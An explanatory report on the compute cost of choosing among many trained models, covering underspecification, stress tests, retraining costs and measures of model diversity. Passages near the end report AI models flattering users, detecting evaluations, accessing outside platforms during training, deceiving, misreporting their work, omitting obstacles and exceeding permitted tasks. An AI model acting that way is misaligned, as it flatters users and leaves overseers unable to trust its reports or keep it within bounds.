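# The compute cost of choosing among many trained models, and cheaper sources of varied candidates

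## Why one training recipe yields many different models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs match a set of examples. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order, so training twice with the same recipe produces two different models. They usually score about the same on ordinary tests but can behave quite differently on inputs those tests leave out, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

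A developer can use this variation by training several models and keeping the one that does best on further tests. This is easy with a small model, but repeating the whole training of a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, costs far too much for most developers. They need a cheaper way to get a varied set of models, or candidate pool, to choose from.

### The stages of training

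Large models go through at least two stages of training. The first, pretraining, usually takes the most compute and trains the model on a large general collection of data, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights, training the model on a narrower task, or on instructions and people's preferences between answers. Developers of chat models call this second stage post-training, and the International AI Safety Report finds that gains in capability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

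The model is a stack of layers, each a block of weights that transforms the output of the layer below. The final layer turns the network's internal description of an input (its features) into an answer. A developer can retrain only that layer.

A training run generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed. In pretraining, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on cognitive biases in language models, names the same two influences for fine-tuning. Most weights in fine-tuning start at their pretrained values, however, so the seed sets initial values only for weights the developer adds. A single run can also yield several models, because developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. For example, the makers of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, released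 nine runs with different seeds, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines each at 154 checkpoints, for a total of 1,386 sets of weights from one recipe.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual workflow. The developer splits the data at random into a training part and a validation part, chooses a type of network, adjusts its weights to lower the average error on the training part, and then uses the error on the validation part to refine the earlier choices by trial and error. Because the split is random, the two parts are similar. If all the birds in the training data sit in trees, the held-out birds probably do too, so a good held-out score is little evidence that the model can recognize birds anywhere else.

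### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure that trains and validates a model. It calls a pipeline underspecified if the same pipeline can return many distinct models with equally strong held-out performance.

Formally, the risk of a predictor *f* is its average loss over the distribution *P* from which the training data come: R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(x), y)], where ℓ measures how far the output *f*(x) is from the correct label y. Many predictors can come close to the lowest achievable risk. D'Amour and colleagues call these risk-equivalent near-optimal predictors and write F* for the set of them. The pipeline returns one member of F*. If the members behave differently on data unlike *P*, held-out performance does not show which ones behave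 well there.

They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10, for example, has infinitely many equally good solutions, and picking one requires another condition.

An example from Teney and colleagues reduces to a system with more unknowns than equations. Birds mostly appear in natural surroundings and cars in cities, so a classifier can label most photographs correctly from either the object's shape or the background. A toy classifier could give each photograph the score a·s + b·g, where s is 1 if the object is bird-shaped and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 if the background is greenery and 0 otherwise. A score above one half means "bird". In the training photographs s and g always agree, so the data give only one equation, a + b = 1, for the two unknowns.

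The random seed sets the starting values of a and b, and training never changes the difference between them. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since s and g always agree in the training photographs, a and b always change by the same amount. A run that starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.1 ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, while a run that starts at a = −0.2 and b = 0.3 ends at a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. Both classifiers are perfect on held-out photographs, but given a bird in a street (s = 1, g = 0), only the first answers "bird".

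Real networks have millions of weights and can't be solved on paper, but experiments show the same pattern. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They performed almost equally well on the ordinary validation images. On copies of the images with added blur, pixelation and similar damage, their accuracy on some of the tests varied by orders of magnitude more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a milder case in language models. Three pretraining runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of downstream benchmarks, while their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, spread over 1.6 points. Three runs are too few to say much about the size of that spread.

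### Three kinds of stress test

A developer needs a stress test to find differences between models that do not show up in held-out performance. A stress test evaluates a behaviour that the ordinary test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified test splits an existing test set into groups and compares performance between them. One example is a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs, scored separately for patients with different skin types. Overall accuracy stayed stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within the groups varied more than ordinary validation would suggest.

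A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The damaged images above are one example. In another, models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina were tested on images from a type of camera not used in their training data. Their performance on these images varied more with the seed than their scores on the standard test did.

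A contrastive test changes one thing about an input that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. In one of the paper's examples, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The tester pairs "a doctor is walking" first with "a man is walking", then with "a woman is walking". A consistent gap between the ratings means that the model associates the profession with one gender. The size of that gap also varied with the seed.

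### Failures that every run shares

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure as reasons a model can fail in use. Whether choosing among runs can help depends on which one caused the failure.

Their example of a structural failure is a skin cancer classifier. Clinicians often mark suspicious spots with ink, so ink is correlated with cancer in clinical photographs. Training pushes every run towards this shortcut, because classifiers that use the ink score better than those that ignore it, even on held-out photographs. In an underspecified failure, by contrast, a predictor without the shortcut does as well on held-out data as one with it, so some runs may avoid the shortcut by luck.

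Suppose that in the toy classifier's training data, leaves hide the bird in one photograph out of twenty, so that s = 0 although the label is "bird". Those photographs add a second condition, b = 1, which together with a + b = 1 forces a = 0. Every seed then produces the same classifier, which uses only the background, so training more seeds would never produce one that recognises a bird in a street. That would require different data or a different training objective.

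Sometimes the training data allow several solutions, but ordinary training keeps finding the same one. Teney and colleagues built images from four tiles (a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), and in the training set each tile alone predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the digit, because digits are easier to learn. Its accuracy was 99.8 per cent when only the digit carried information, but about 50 per cent, which is chance, when only the house number or the vehicle did. The researchers found the other solutions by adding penalties that forced several models to rely on different features. A developer who only changes the seed will find this kind of fault as hard to remove as a structural one.

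D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation across seeds as a conservative probe of F*, which contains at least this much variety and possibly more. A fault shared by every run in a small pool is also weak evidence that all runs would have it. If 26 per cent of runs avoided the fault, ten runs would still all have it about one time in twenty.

### Choosing among candidates

The seed experiments follow a general procedure of changing something harmless in the pipeline, confirming that held-out performance has not moved, and running the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues used this procedure to diagnose underspecification. They also discuss resolving underspecification by adding criteria for choosing from F*, which turns the procedure into a way to select models.

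1. Produce several candidates with one recipe, for instance by changing the seed.
2. Measure their held-out performance and discard those that fall clearly below the best.
3. Run stress tests on the remainder.
4. Keep the candidate that does best on them.

American law on disparate impact covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever their intent. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues from it that companies should look for alternatives to their scoring models. Two models can each be right about 80 per cent of people but wrong about different people, so one may be less discriminatory than the other. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) requires an alternative to match the performance of a baseline model that is already fit for use before the two are compared on fairness. The 2024 paper claims that with some effort a company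 can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its baseline, though hardly ever the least discriminatory one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) makes the case for a legal duty depend on how much such a search improves on taking an arbitrary model of equal accuracy.

Selection works only if the tests can tell a good candidate from a bad one. This is hard because stress tests tend to agree only weakly with one another. Teney and colleagues trained models to sort microscope images of tissue from several hospitals into tumour and normal. They used two test sets, each from hospitals absent from the training data, and different models did best on each. Accuracy on a small sample from the place of use, one per cent of the final test images (fewer than a thousand), had a 99.87 per cent correlation with accuracy on the whole set. Even less information may be enough when a developer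 has only two candidates to separate, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that decides between them.

It is often unclear what to test for in a chat model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline evaluations had missed the fault, and that it launched the update because trials with users were favourable, although some testers had found the model slightly "off". OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the user trials also measured those reactions, among other things, so a more flattering candidate would probably have won. A newer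 difficulty is that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to the International AI Safety Report, as described in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Even a perfect test cannot find a good model in a pool that has none, and good models can be rare. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks, identical except for the seed, on statements about the geometry of cities. They then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on angles between cities in different parts. All 278 finished pretraining with losses within a 5 per cent band, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 reached 0.30. Held-out loss did not help identify those 15.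 The 27 networks with the lowest loss included two of them, about as many as a random draw would.

At a rate of 15 in 278, the probability of getting at least one such network is about 43 per cent with ten independent pretraining runs and about 94 per cent with fifty. The rate comes from six-layer networks in a synthetic world, so it can't be assumed to hold for a commercial language model. The calculation also assumes independent runs, which a developer with one expensive pretrained model does not have. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their networks fourteen times each, both the good and the bad networks stayed that way, and only those near the boundary changed much.

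A developer with one pretraining run can get cheaper candidates by saving checkpoints from that run, repeating fine-tuning with new seeds, or retraining the final layers, but all of these models share the same pretraining. Independent pretraining runs are available only if someone has already paid for several and published the resulting models. Each of these pools may contain a model that avoids a given fault of the original, or only near-copies of the original with slightly different scores, and the developer has to find out which.

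## What each kind of candidate costs

The cost of a candidate pool depends on which stages of training the developer repeats for each new candidate. Let P be the cost of pretraining, F the cost of fine-tuning and E the cost of testing one finished model. A pool of N candidates then costs:

- N(P + F + E) with full retraining, which repeats every stage;
- P + N(F + E) with fine-tuning seeds, which share one pretrained model;
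- about P + F + NE with checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, or with new final layers on one finished model, since only the testing repeats.

The last formula leaves out small extras, such as storing the copies or training a new final layer. The second formula applies instead to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, because each usually needs its own fine-tuning before use.

With the invented values P = 100, F = 2, E = 1 and N = 20, full retraining takes 2,060 units of compute, fine-tuning with different seeds takes 160, and using checkpoints or new final layers takes 122. The developer needs at least one model anyway, which takes 103 units, so the other 19 candidates add 1,957, 57 or 19 units respectively. A developer who can download 20 models that someone else pretrained from different seeds uses only N(F + E), or 60 units.

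### What one large run costs

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so most available figures are third-party estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s (AI chips) for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give about $370 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

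Twenty runs at the middle value would cost about $7.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total on computing for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors.

For most models, the size of the cluster isn't known, and analysts start instead from the number of arithmetic operations in the run, abbreviated FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI estimate, convert operations to dollars as follows:

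cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, here 9.89 × 10¹⁴. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which Denain and Wu take to be 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ operations cost about $22 million, so Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost roughly $22 million to $110 million. Denain and Wu chose their utilisation for a chip with slower memory and connections than the H100, so the true cost for GPT-4o may be lower.

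Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and budgets have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in its *Form S-1* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first six months of 2026 was $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

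A larger budget doesn't always lead to a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI expected the growth to resume, though perhaps not for long.

### Final runs are a small part of the research bill

Developers also spend compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu calculated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final runs of released models, counting both pretraining and post-training. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, spent only $141 million and $216 million on research and development compute, according to their share-listing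 documents. The final-run costs are third-party estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound.

These shares make full retraining look less expensive. Training with a second seed needs no new experiments, because the recipe is already settled. Repeating every final run once would have raised OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute by about a tenth. Training ten versions of each model would have raised it by 86 per cent, and would have tripled MiniMax's spending. A large developer could pay for a second or third independent run of an important model, but a pool of twenty would take up most of its research budget.

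### Post-training and testing

Estimates of F are much weaker. Epoch AI had no direct figure for OpenAI's o-series, a family of models trained to reason at length before answering. It presumed that OpenAI built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the pretrained base model.

Post-training may cost more in dollars than those percentages suggest. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Chips spend much of this time generating text, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu take utilisation in reinforcement learning to be 5 to 20 per cent, and their appendix uses an even lower range. The midpoints of their main ranges are 12.5 per cent for reinforcement learning and 25 per cent for pretraining,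 so an operation in reinforcement learning costs about twice as much. At that rate, post-training that uses 30 per cent as many operations as pretraining costs about 60 per cent as much.

The table below keeps P = 100, E = 1 and N = 20 and varies F over this range.

| Kind of pool | F = 1 | F = 30 | F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 2,040 | 2,620 | 3,220 |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 140 | 720 | 1,320 |
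| Checkpoints or new final layers | 121 | 150 | 180 |

If post-training takes little compute, fine-tuning seeds take little more than checkpoints. If post-training takes 60 per cent as much compute as pretraining, fine-tuning seeds take seven times as much as checkpoints, and full retraining takes only 2.4 times as much as fine-tuning seeds. A developer could lower F by repeating only the last part of post-training.

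Testing used to be a small expense, and short automated tests still are. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, cost more. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports OpenAI's own figures for Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model when it came out in September 2026, costs $23.80 per task, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol costs $5.47. At the higher price, testing one candidate on a thousand tasks costs about $24,000, which is negligible beside a $370 million pretraining run.

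Testing costs more when the fault is rarer. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester must run about three times the average number of tasks between failures. A fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes 3,000 tasks, or $71,000. One that appears once in 100,000 tasks takes 300,000, or $7.1 million per candidate and $143 million for twenty candidates. OpenAI presumably pays less than these prices, but its cost also rises in proportion to the fault's rarity.

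Developers can use less compute by running only part of a benchmark and predicting the rest of the results. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such predictions fail for the best-performing models, so a developer who relies on them may overlook the best candidate.

Some tests also need people outside the company. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the outside testers for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, included the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation SecureBio. Outside testers can't examine twenty candidates as easily as one, so a developer would more likely run cheap tests on all N candidates and expensive tests on only the k best. The total testing cost is then NE₁ + kE₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the costs per model of the cheap and expensive tests.

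### What extra candidates buy

Suppose each candidate passes the stress tests with probability p, independently of the others. All N candidates fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.05, that chance is 40 per cent with ten candidates and 64 per cent with twenty. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59.

When p, the share of candidates that pass, is small, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes takes roughly 3/p candidates. If half pass, five are enough. If one in a hundred passes, it takes 299. If one in twenty passes, it takes 59, and 59 pretraining runs at $370 million each would cost about $22 billion, more than two-fifths of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. Retraining is a reasonable remedy for faults that a good share of runs avoid, but it is impractical for a large model when hardly any do.

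Often there is no pass mark, and the developer wants the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best of ten independent candidates is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the mean. The expected best of 100 is 2.51 above, so ten times the compute adds less than one standard deviation.

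How much this is worth depends on how widely the scores vary. The three pretraining runs described earlier had scores on the grammar test BLiMP that spanned 1.6 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of three normal draws is 1.69 standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The best of ten runs would then score about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.4 points. Even if this rough estimate holds, a developer would hardly pretrain a large model ten times for 1.5 points on a grammar test, though avoiding a serious safety fault might be worth the money.

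Both calculations assume independent candidates, and the gain is smaller when candidates share a pretraining run. The winner's test score also tends to overstate how good it is, because selection favours lucky measurements.

### When full retraining is affordable

For small models, these costs are not a serious obstacle. By Denain and Wu's formula, with the same utilisation and rent as before, a run of 10²¹ operations costs about $2,200, and 59 such runs cost about $130,000. Yang and Park could pretrain 278 networks because each was tiny.

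Models for one narrow job are often small too, such as a hospital's classifier for retinal photographs. Researchers can repeat training at that scale, as they did for the fifty ResNet-50 classifiers described earlier. Full retraining is the simplest choice for such a developer because it gives independent candidates, so the developer doesn't have to work out what a shared pretraining run might have fixed in all of them.

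Large developers also train many models for experiments or for releases that they later abandon. Using those models as candidates would take almost no extra compute. But they usually differ from the final model in size or recipe, and a smaller model would rarely match the final model's held-out performance. For selection, they are mostly useful for predicting how the large run will turn out.

Substitutes that take less compute can also give misleading results. König and colleagues note that researchers often fine-tune a finished model on some data to learn what would have happened if the data had been part of pretraining. In privacy studies, this tends to overestimate how easily an attacker can recover training data, because fine-tuning usually uses each example several times and pretraining only once. A developer who fine-tunes instead of retraining could likewise draw the wrong conclusion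 about what retraining would have produced.

### Time and chips

König and colleagues describe developers as making design decisions "at a scale so large that models can only be trained once". Chips and time limit developers as well as money. If the run for GPT-4.5 took about 120 days on 65,000 chips, 59 such runs side by side would need 3.8 million chips. The developer could instead train candidates one after another and stop at the first that passes. At p = 0.05, with a limit of 59, this takes 19 runs on average, which would last more than six years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

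A developer can't always get more chips at short notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic pays more per unit for compute bought at short notice, and that it links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic manages its compute as a single resource for all its work and says customers want more than it can supply, so an extra training run may take compute away from paying customers.

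In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them, or almost seven dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. If additional compute earned revenue at the same rate, a $100 million run that used compute needed to serve customers would cost nearly $700 million in sales. A run that used compute meant for experiments would not directly reduce sales, but it would slow the research behind the next model.

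Training a very capable model can also be dangerous in itself. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in 2026 after test versions accessed outside platforms, and resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet. Each additional candidate this capable is another system to contain during training.

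### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. But it was better than earlier models at complex tasks without human help, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

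The decision is a real example of a stress test outweighing ordinary measures of performance. The preceding model had done well on staying within its task, but that did not guarantee a good result for the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

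24 Chasa reports that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models. In terms of the formulas, a replacement would reuse P and need new compute of only F + E. If F is 2 per cent of P, that is almost nothing beside a new pretraining run. If F is 60 per cent of P, it is a large amount, though still well below P + F + E. The reports describe one finished model that failed, and do not mention other candidates OpenAI could have picked instead.

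About seven weeks later, on 17 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Seven weeks is shorter than the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5's run, which fits the reported plan to reuse the base model. The timing doesn't prove reuse, since OpenAI could have started another pretraining run months earlier, and Bloomberg does not report which base model GPT-6.2 uses.

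GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's standard for release, but it still had some faults of the kind that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, quoted by thezvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

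## How to measure whether a pool of models is varied

Testing twenty near-copies of one model takes as much compute as testing twenty different models, but reveals little more than testing one. A developer therefore needs to know how much the candidates differ before running compute-intensive tests. Most measures compare the models' outputs to estimate what researchers call functional diversity. Others compare the activity inside the networks.

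### Disagreement between two models

The simplest measure is churn, or disagreement, which is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree.

Two classifiers that choose between two answers and are each right 84 per cent of the time never disagree if they err on the same inputs, and disagree on 32 per cent of inputs if they never err together. If their errors are independent, the chance that they disagree on an input is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27 per cent. At this accuracy, even a churn (rate of disagreement) of 20 per cent means that the two models share more errors than they would by chance.

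The same churn can indicate more or less variety depending on the models' accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 90.5 per cent of items. On two-answer questions, independent errors at that accuracy would therefore produce a churn of about 9.5 per cent. When two models' accuracies differ, their churn is at least the gap between those accuracies. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of two classifiers that are right 90 and 91 per cent of the time, which can disagree on anything from 1 to 19 per cent of inputs.

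Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times per dataset, with new starting weights, data order and random image alterations each time. The table compares their results for three datasets with the limit and the figure for independent errors. These datasets have more than two classes, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The last column therefore gives the minimum rate at which independent models would disagree.

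| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Sum of error rates | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% | 11.3% or more |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% or more |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% | 36.5% or more |

Models' accuracy limits how often they can disagree (their churn) but doesn't determine it. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models were about equally accurate, but the CIFAR-100 models disagreed far more. On all three datasets, models from different runs shared many of their errors.

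Churn can also be high for trivial reasons. In a further experiment with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, churn was 8.0 per cent when runs differed in both starting weights and data order, and 5.7 per cent when they differed only in data order. When both were the same, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7 per cent on GPUs, whose arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly. Tiny differences in arithmetic thus produced nearly half the churn of a complete change of seed, so churn is weak evidence that two models have learned different ways of solving the task.

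### Probabilities instead of answers

Classifiers usually give each class a probability and answer with the most probable one. Churn compares only the answers, not the probabilities. Hsu and Calmon point out in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) that a model that gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore disagrees with one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, though the two models are almost identical. Two models also count as agreeing when one gives their shared answer a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.51.

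Bhojanapalli and colleagues use a softer version called surrogate churn. For each input, it divides each model's probabilities by that model's largest one, adds up the absolute differences between the two models over all classes, and halves the total. It then averages the results over inputs. The near-tie above scores 0.04, and the pair with 99 and 51 per cent confidence scores 0.48. Surrogate churn on ImageNet was 35 per cent, so near-ties alone can't explain the disagreement there.

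But surrogate churn also depends on how confident the models are. Adding a penalty that made CIFAR-100 models more confident cut surrogate churn from 37.2 to 28.8 per cent, but ordinary churn only from 26.8 to 25.6 per cent. A developer who compares a confident pool with a less confident one could therefore mistake the difference in confidence for a difference in variety.

To measure even ordinary churn for a chat model, the developer first has to sort replies into categories, such as "refused" and "complied", because two replies almost never match word for word. The measured churn depends on the categories chosen.

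### Ambiguity and the Rashomon set

Churn compares two models at a time. For a whole pool, researchers use the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. Hsu and Calmon recount that he retrained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

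Researchers can't list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so they build an empirical Rashomon set. They train a number of models, or make variants of one by switching off neurons at random, as in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), and keep those within the tolerance. The set's ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two of its models give different answers. Its discrepancy is the largest churn between a baseline model and any other model in the set.

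Models with similar accuracy can disagree on many predictions. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarises results by Marx, Calmon and Ustun on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the baseline disagreed with it on over 17 per cent of predictions. The choice of model could change the prediction for 44 per cent of people.

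Ambiguity can be high even when every pair of models is nearly identical. If each of 100 models differs from the others on a different one of 100 inputs, any two models disagree on 2 per cent of inputs, but the pool's ambiguity is 100 per cent. Adding a model can raise a pool's ambiguity but never lower it, so comparing the ambiguity of pools of different sizes is misleading.

The result also depends on how the developer defines "good". *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that ambiguity and discrepancy changed considerably depending on whether the models had near-best loss, ranking quality or calibration (how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies). A single figure can also hide differences between groups of people. On a dataset about violent reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that models within a 1 per cent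 tolerance gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people.

Hsu and Calmon's own measure, Rashomon capacity, uses probabilities and gives one number per input. Each model *i* in the set has a list of class probabilities pᵢ for that input. The calculation looks for a central list q that is as close as possible to all of them on average, then weights the models so that this average distance is as large as possible:

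C = max over weights w, min over q, of Σ wᵢ · KL(pᵢ ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits. The capacity is 2 to the power C. It is 1 when all models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes when each class has at least one model in the set that is certain of it.

In one of Hsu and Calmon's examples, three models give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, for a capacity of 1.01. Two models that give it 0.85 and 0.10 have a capacity of 1.37, so the smaller set is more varied. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small even when the models differ a lot. In this example, a reader might not guess from a capacity of 1.37, out of a possible 2, that the two models confidently contradict each other.

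Models trained from different seeds give only a lower estimate of how much predictions vary across all models within the loss tolerance. Hsu and Calmon compared 100 models trained from different starting weights with models they made by adjusting a trained model's weights to raise one class's probability on one input until the loss reached the tolerance. The adjusted models gave higher capacities, meaning their predictions varied more. A developer who only changes the seed would probably not find most of these models.

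They also found that a few models can show most of the variation in a large pool. On COMPAS, ten models out of 163 were enough when picked one at a time to add the most capacity. This could help a developer choose which candidates to put through the compute-intensive tests, but only if models that differ on ordinary inputs also differ on those tests.

### Overlap of errors

Another approach corrects agreement for accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which asks whether two models get the same items right and wrong, and compares the answer with chance:

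κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models with accuracies p and r are independent, their expected agreement is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is about 0.73 for the two classifiers at 84 per cent accuracy. κ is then 1 at a churn of zero, 0.26 at 20 per cent, 0 at 27 per cent and −0.19 at the maximum of 32 per cent.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret these numbers. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's successes and failures on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. κ then equals the share copied. At a churn of 20 per cent, the second classifier behaves as if it copied the first on about a quarter of the items.

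κ has gaps of its own. It has no value when both models are perfect, and it is zero when exactly one is, whatever the other does. It can't be high when the accuracies are far apart. It also counts only right and wrong, so two models that make different mistakes on the same item count as agreeing. For a safety test, this can matter: refusing a harmless request and answering it with false information are both failures, but a developer may prefer one to the other.

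### Variety on ordinary inputs and on stress tests

All of these measures depend on which inputs the developer uses. The table below uses invented data to show two pools of three models. Each model answers ten ordinary questions, with two possible answers each, and takes a five-item stress test.

| Model | Ordinary questions it gets wrong | Ordinary accuracy | Stress test items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
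| A1 | 1 and 2 | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| A2 | 3 and 4 | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| A3 | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| B1 | 1 and 2 | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| B2 | 1 and 2 | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| B3 | 1 and 2 | 80% | 5 of 5 |

On the ordinary questions, any two models in pool A disagree 40 per cent of the time, the pool's ambiguity is 60 per cent and κ is −0.25, which is less overlap than chance. The models in pool B give identical answers, so their churn and ambiguity are zero and κ is 1. Pool A is more varied by every measure so far, but choosing among its models gains nothing on the stress test, while pool B contains a model that passes every item.

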